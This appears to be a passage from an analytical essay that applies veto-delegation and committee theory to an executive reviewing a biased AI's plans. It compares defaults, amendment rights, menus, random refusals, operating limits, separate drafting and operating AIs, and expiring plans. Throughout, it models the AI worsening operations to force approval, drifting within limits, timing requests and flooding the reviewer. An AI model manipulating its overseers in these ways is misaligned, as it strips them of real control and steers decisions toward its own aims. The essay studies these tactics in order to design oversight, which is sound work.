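His example uses a scale from 0 to 1, which we can read as the share of cash flow that goes into expansion. The best share for the executive, ω, depends on next year's demand and is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Only the AI knows ω, and its preferred share is always ω + b, where b = 0.2. The executive's loss is the squared distance between ω and the actual share.

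Suppose she sets the default at 0.8. When ω is 0.3, the AI proposes 0.5, and she can work out from the plan that ω is 0.3. She would prefer 0.3, but her only choices are a plan 0.2 too high and a default 0.5 too high, so she approves the plan. The AI gets its ideal this way whenever ω is at most 0.6. When ω is higher, its ideal is above 0.8, but she refuses any such plan, so the outcome is 0.8.

Her refusals make sense even though she doesn't know ω. If the AI asks for 0.9, she can infer that ω is above 0.65, since otherwise the AI would prefer the default. Values from 0.65 to 1 average 0.825, which is closer to 0.8 than to 0.9. The same reasoning works for any plan above 0.8.

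In six cases out of ten, then, the outcome is exactly 0.2 too high, and in the other four it is 0.8, which is right on average. Her expected loss is

$$b^2(1-2b)+\tfrac{2}{3}b^3=b^2-\tfrac{4}{3}b^3\approx 0.029$$

(The discussion paper, Mylovanov (2005), *Veto-Based Delegation*, puts the point where the AI starts settling for the default at 1 − b in its opening example. This looks like a slip, because a later formula in the same paper gives 1 − 2b, or 0.6.)

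Suppose the AI runs operations and can lower their quality whenever she refuses a plan. A drop that adds 0.04 to her loss is enough to make her approve, because no plan the AI wants is worse for her than that. She then approves ω + 0.2 in every case, and her expected loss is 0.04. If she decided alone, knowing nothing about ω, she would choose 0.5 and expect a loss of 0.083. The earlier loss and these two are as bad for her as always being 17, 20 and 29 percentage points from her ideal, respectively.

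Losing control of the default raises her loss by more than a third, but she still does much better than she would without the AI. An executive who discovers that the AI controls her fallback may be right to keep using it, but that depends on her having little information of her own. If her own analysts could tell her only whether ω was above or below 0.5, she could decide alone with an expected loss of 0.021, which is lower than her loss under the veto even with the best default.

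### Why she has to give up discretion

Suppose the executive could also choose 0.5 after refusing a plan. When the AI proposed 0.6, she would infer that ω was 0.4, refuse, and choose 0.5, which is closer to 0.4. The AI would anticipate this and stop writing plans that reveal ω. Mylovanov shows that the best outcome remains possible only if she can choose exactly one of the decisions she would normally approve after a refusal, and it is the most extreme one, 0.8.

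This is hard for her, because she has to keep approving plans that she knows are 0.2 too high. The AI also has to expect that she will. The same veto rule can support other patterns of behaviour, so it helps if both sides know which one they are following. Mylovanov mentions that NASA and the US Congress have documented their expectations about how NASA should carry out the law that funds it.

The principle can fail if the AI favors too much expansion in bad years and too little in good ones. A system that always drafted conventional plans might do this. In that case, no default can reproduce every outcome a binding rule could achieve. In Mylovanov's example of this kind, however, the principal does best by letting the agent decide freely, and a default in the middle of the range has the same result.

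### When no veto is better than a veto

With a default that she did not choose, the executive may be better off without a veto. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict of interest is extreme. As Mylovanov restates the result for this example, letting the agent decide is better whenever

$$b\le\frac{1-p_0}{3}$$

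where p₀ is the default. With b = 0.2, this covers any default from 0 to 0.4.

Suppose the default is 0.4. If the AI proposed 0.5 when ω was 0.3, she would refuse, since the default is closer to 0.3 than the plan is. The AI therefore has to write plans that hide ω, and she loses more from knowing less than she gains from the veto. She would be better off if the AI made the default bad enough for her to approve everything. The claim that an AI-run fallback harms the executive is weakest here, where the AI knows far more than she does and wants nearly the same thing.

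Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes Dessein's conclusion. In his model, a veto is better than delegation for any feasible difference in preferences if it makes the agent drop low-quality plans it would carry out under delegation, and if such plans are common enough. But an AI that lets operations deteriorate could still get some of those plans approved.

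### Would a right to amend help?

Many legislatures restrict their own right to amend what a committee proposes, even though their members could usually vote these restrictions down. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) offers an explanation. Under an open rule, the legislature can change a bill in any way, while under a closed rule it can only choose between the bill and the status quo. A committee that knows more than the legislature has a reason to be vague under an open rule, because the legislature would use anything it learned to rewrite the bill.

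Under their formula for the open rule, an AI with b = 0.2 can credibly tell the executive at most whether ω is above or below 0.1. With so little information, her expected loss is 0.061, higher than if the AI controlled the default and she approved everything.

| AI's bias, b | Her best default | Loss with that default | Loss if the AI makes her approve everything | Loss if she can amend | Loss if she decides alone |
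|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Control of the default hardly matters when the AI's bias is small. When the bias is between about 0.29 and 0.5, the veto holder does better with the AI than alone if she controls the default, but worse than alone if the AI has ruined it.

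Gilligan and Krehbiel give a second reason for closed rules. Research takes the committee time and effort, but under an open rule the legislature benefits from it as much as the committee does, so the committee often does too little of it. This may matter less for an AI that gathers data whenever someone tells it to.

A right to amend looks much better in the running example, where the executive already knows that her ideal is 40. She can cross out 80 and write 40, however bad the fallback is. A company could also combine the two rules. The executive could amend the total that goes into expansion, because she and the AI want different totals, but only approve or reject the list of sites, because the AI knows more about them. Neither rule ensures that the AI carries out the amended plan well.

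There is some laboratory evidence that biased proposers can still be useful. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) reports an experiment in which two committee members, whose information differed from the legislature's, made recommendations under open and closed rules. Despite their biases, the members improved the legislature's decisions. However, an executive with a single AI cannot compare two such sources.

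### Asking for a menu

The executive could also ask for several plans instead of one. Kartik and colleagues show that a proposer who doesn't know the approver's ideal may offer a menu without being asked, to reduce the risk of a veto. Suppose the fallback is 20, the AI's ideal is 80, and the higher a value in that range, the less likely it is to be the executive's ideal. The AI's best menu is then everything from 20 to 80, and an executive whose ideal is 40 picks 40.

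The menu gets shorter as the AI becomes more confident that she shares its aims. If it knows that her ideal is 40, it needs to offer only the plan for 60. A company rule requiring the AI to submit three options would change little, because the AI could submit plans for 60, 70 and 80.

The rule works better if it specifies the options, such as one plan each for 40, 60 and 80. The executive can then choose the plan for 40 whatever the fallback is, unless the AI writes that plan badly. If the flaws in that plan are as bad for her as 25 points of distance, she is better off with the plan for 60. She would need someone else to judge whether the flaws were avoidable.

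### Refusing good plans at random

In Mylovanov's example, the AI wants less expansion when demand is low. An AI that wants as much expansion as possible whatever the demand would always propose the most that a fixed rule allows, so she would learn nothing from its plans. Hu and Lei (2022) find in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* that the best rule for dealing with such an agent is to commit to refusing some plans at random.

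In their simplest example, a policy maker can choose a mild policy, an aggressive policy or the status quo. Only one of the two new policies is suitable. Each is equally likely to be the suitable one, and only the adviser knows which it is. The policy maker gains 1 from the suitable policy, loses 3 from the unsuitable one, and gets 0 from the status quo. The adviser values the status quo at 0, the mild policy at 1 and the aggressive one at 2, whichever is suitable. If the policy maker always approves the mild policy and refuses the aggressive one half the time, both proposals are worth an average of 1 to the adviser, who therefore gains nothing by lying. With honest advice, the policy maker's average gain is 3/4, compared with 0 from ignoring the adviser.

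Such a rule is hard to keep, because the policy maker knows that an honest adviser's aggressive proposal is a good one when she refuses it. The rule also works only if the adviser dislikes a refusal. Suppose an AI runs operations and has let them drift until a refusal is worth 1 to it. Proposing the aggressive policy would then be worth 1.5 to it on average, so the AI would always propose it. To keep the AI honest, the executive would have to refuse every aggressive plan, and her average gain would fall to 1/2.

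### A default that people write in advance

A company could apply Mylovanov's result most directly by having its staff write a modest plan each year before the AI submits its own. The staff's plan would take effect if the executive refused the AI's. The 2006 appropriations act for the US Department of Homeland Security, which Mylovanov cites, created a similar fallback for spending. It provided $340 million for a system to track visitors and immigrants but withheld $160 million until congressional committees approved a spending plan, so a refusal would have left $180 million. For customs computer systems, the same act withheld all $456 million.

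How high the default should be depends on how much the executive knows. Suppose she thinks every value in a range is equally likely to be her ideal. If the range is more than twice as wide as the AI's bias, her best default is the top of the range minus the bias, which gives the 0.8 in Mylovanov's example. If the range is narrower, she should choose the middle. For example, if the AI always wants 40 points more than she does and her ideal is somewhere between 20 and 60, her best default is 40, and the AI's knowledge is of no use to her.

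With a written default, a refusal returns the expansion share to 40, however far it has drifted. The default also protects her from a false forecast of that share. It takes a few weeks of staff time, however, and it can go out of date. If better demand raises her ideal from 40 to 55 during the year, a default of 40 lets the AI obtain 70.

The main weakness of a default is that, in this company, the AI would carry it out. Gilligan and Krehbiel note that when oversight is imperfect, officials may carry out laws in ways legislators did not want. If the AI would run the staff's plan so badly that the executive expected a loss of 40 points, the AI could obtain 80, the same as with no default. The staff's plan may also assume a lease that lapsed in June. A default therefore has to name the people or other supplier who would carry it out, and someone has to check during the year that its leases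 and contracts are still in place.

### Limits on routine operations

A company can restrict in advance what the AI may change without approval. Mylovanov gives the example of lenders who require a company to get their consent before it takes on other debt, makes large acquisitions, raises dividends or replaces executives. Theory also supports such limits. Ball and Gao (2024) explain that a cap on an agent's choices restrains its bias when conditions favour a high decision.

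Suppose expansion's share starts at 40 and the AI may keep it anywhere between 35 and 45. The AI can gain 5 points either by letting the share drift up to 45 or by lowering it to 35 and then getting a plan for 45 approved. At the drift of half a point a month described earlier, it would reach the limit after ten months and need approval to go higher.

Narrow limits require more requests and slow the AI's response to changes in demand. They also cover only what someone thought to measure. If the share has fallen to 35, and a refusal would also cause late deliveries as bad as a further 15-point fall, the AI can get a plan for 60 approved without breaking the limit. A company can reduce this risk by adding minimum standards for maintenance and staffing, which also make it harder for the AI to put off repairs so that it can include them in its next plan.

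Each request to exceed a limit is also a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If the AI asks permission for a large order only the day before the shelves run empty, the executive will probably agree. Requiring such requests a month ahead would help. Resetting the limits every year around the current level would also weaken them, but more gradually. An AI that gained 5 points a year this way would go from 40 to 80 in eight years without exceeding a limit.

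### One system drafts, another operates

Using one AI to draft plans and a different one to run operations makes it much harder to worsen operations deliberately to get a plan approved, because the drafting AI can't change the operations that would continue after a veto. This separation doesn't prevent drift if the AI running operations has a bias of its own.

Opposite biases in the two AIs don't cancel out. Suppose the operating AI is trained to cut costs and lets expansion fall to 20, while the drafting AI favours growth. The drafting AI can then obtain 60. If both had aimed for the executive's ideal, expansion would have stayed at 40. The operating AI's cost-cutting gives the drafting AI leverage instead of restraining it, even if neither system knows about the other.

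The company also loses some of the advantage Fama and Jensen saw in letting the people who know a business both propose and execute plans. A drafting AI that has never run the warehouses will write worse plans unless it gets detailed information from the operating AI, but each exchange makes the two AIs less separate. Buying them from different vendors makes shared biases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

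Some organisations have separated drafting from approval after an expensive mistake. A member of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued an unofficial opinion that a company's product was unsafe, and a competitor used it to drive that company out of business. After the US Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982, the society required someone who had not helped prepare an opinion to review and approve it. An executive who reviews an AI's plans already provides that kind of check, but whoever runs operations still controls what happens if the executive rejects a plan.

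### Plans that expire

Because each approved plan becomes the next fallback, a mistake can last for years. If every plan expires after twelve months, the executive gets a yearly chance to undo earlier approvals and any drift since. Her gain depends on what replaces the expired plan. Suppose expansion has gradually risen to 60 by the expiry date.

| What applies after expiry if she refuses the new plan | Fallback | Outcome |
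|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 80 |
| The current level | 60 | 60 |
| A plan for 40 that staff wrote in advance | 40 | 40 |

If a plan expires and nothing replaces it, the person with the veto faces the threat that Romer and Rosenthal saw in zero-base budgeting, and she is worse off than if the plan never expired. If the current level continues after expiry, as under Oregon's safety net, the AI keeps whatever it has already gained. The expiry date helps her only if a written default then takes effect. In that case the AI must come back for approval even if it would prefer to leave things as they are, which the default alone would not require.

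Existing leases and contracts can keep the default of 40 out of reach, as they can for a new operator. The company could sign shorter contracts, but landlords and suppliers may charge more for them. Annual renewals also take up her time, and if forty plans expire in the same week, she will read few of them closely.

The force of her veto therefore also depends on what happens to plans she doesn't get round to reading. The British Parliament reviews delegated legislation under two procedures. A measure needs explicit approval under the affirmative procedure, but under the negative procedure it becomes law unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. A company that applied the negative procedure to an AI's plans would save its executive much work, but every plan she failed to read would take effect. If the AI can draft plans faster than she can read them, expansion could reach 80 even with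 a perfect default of 40.
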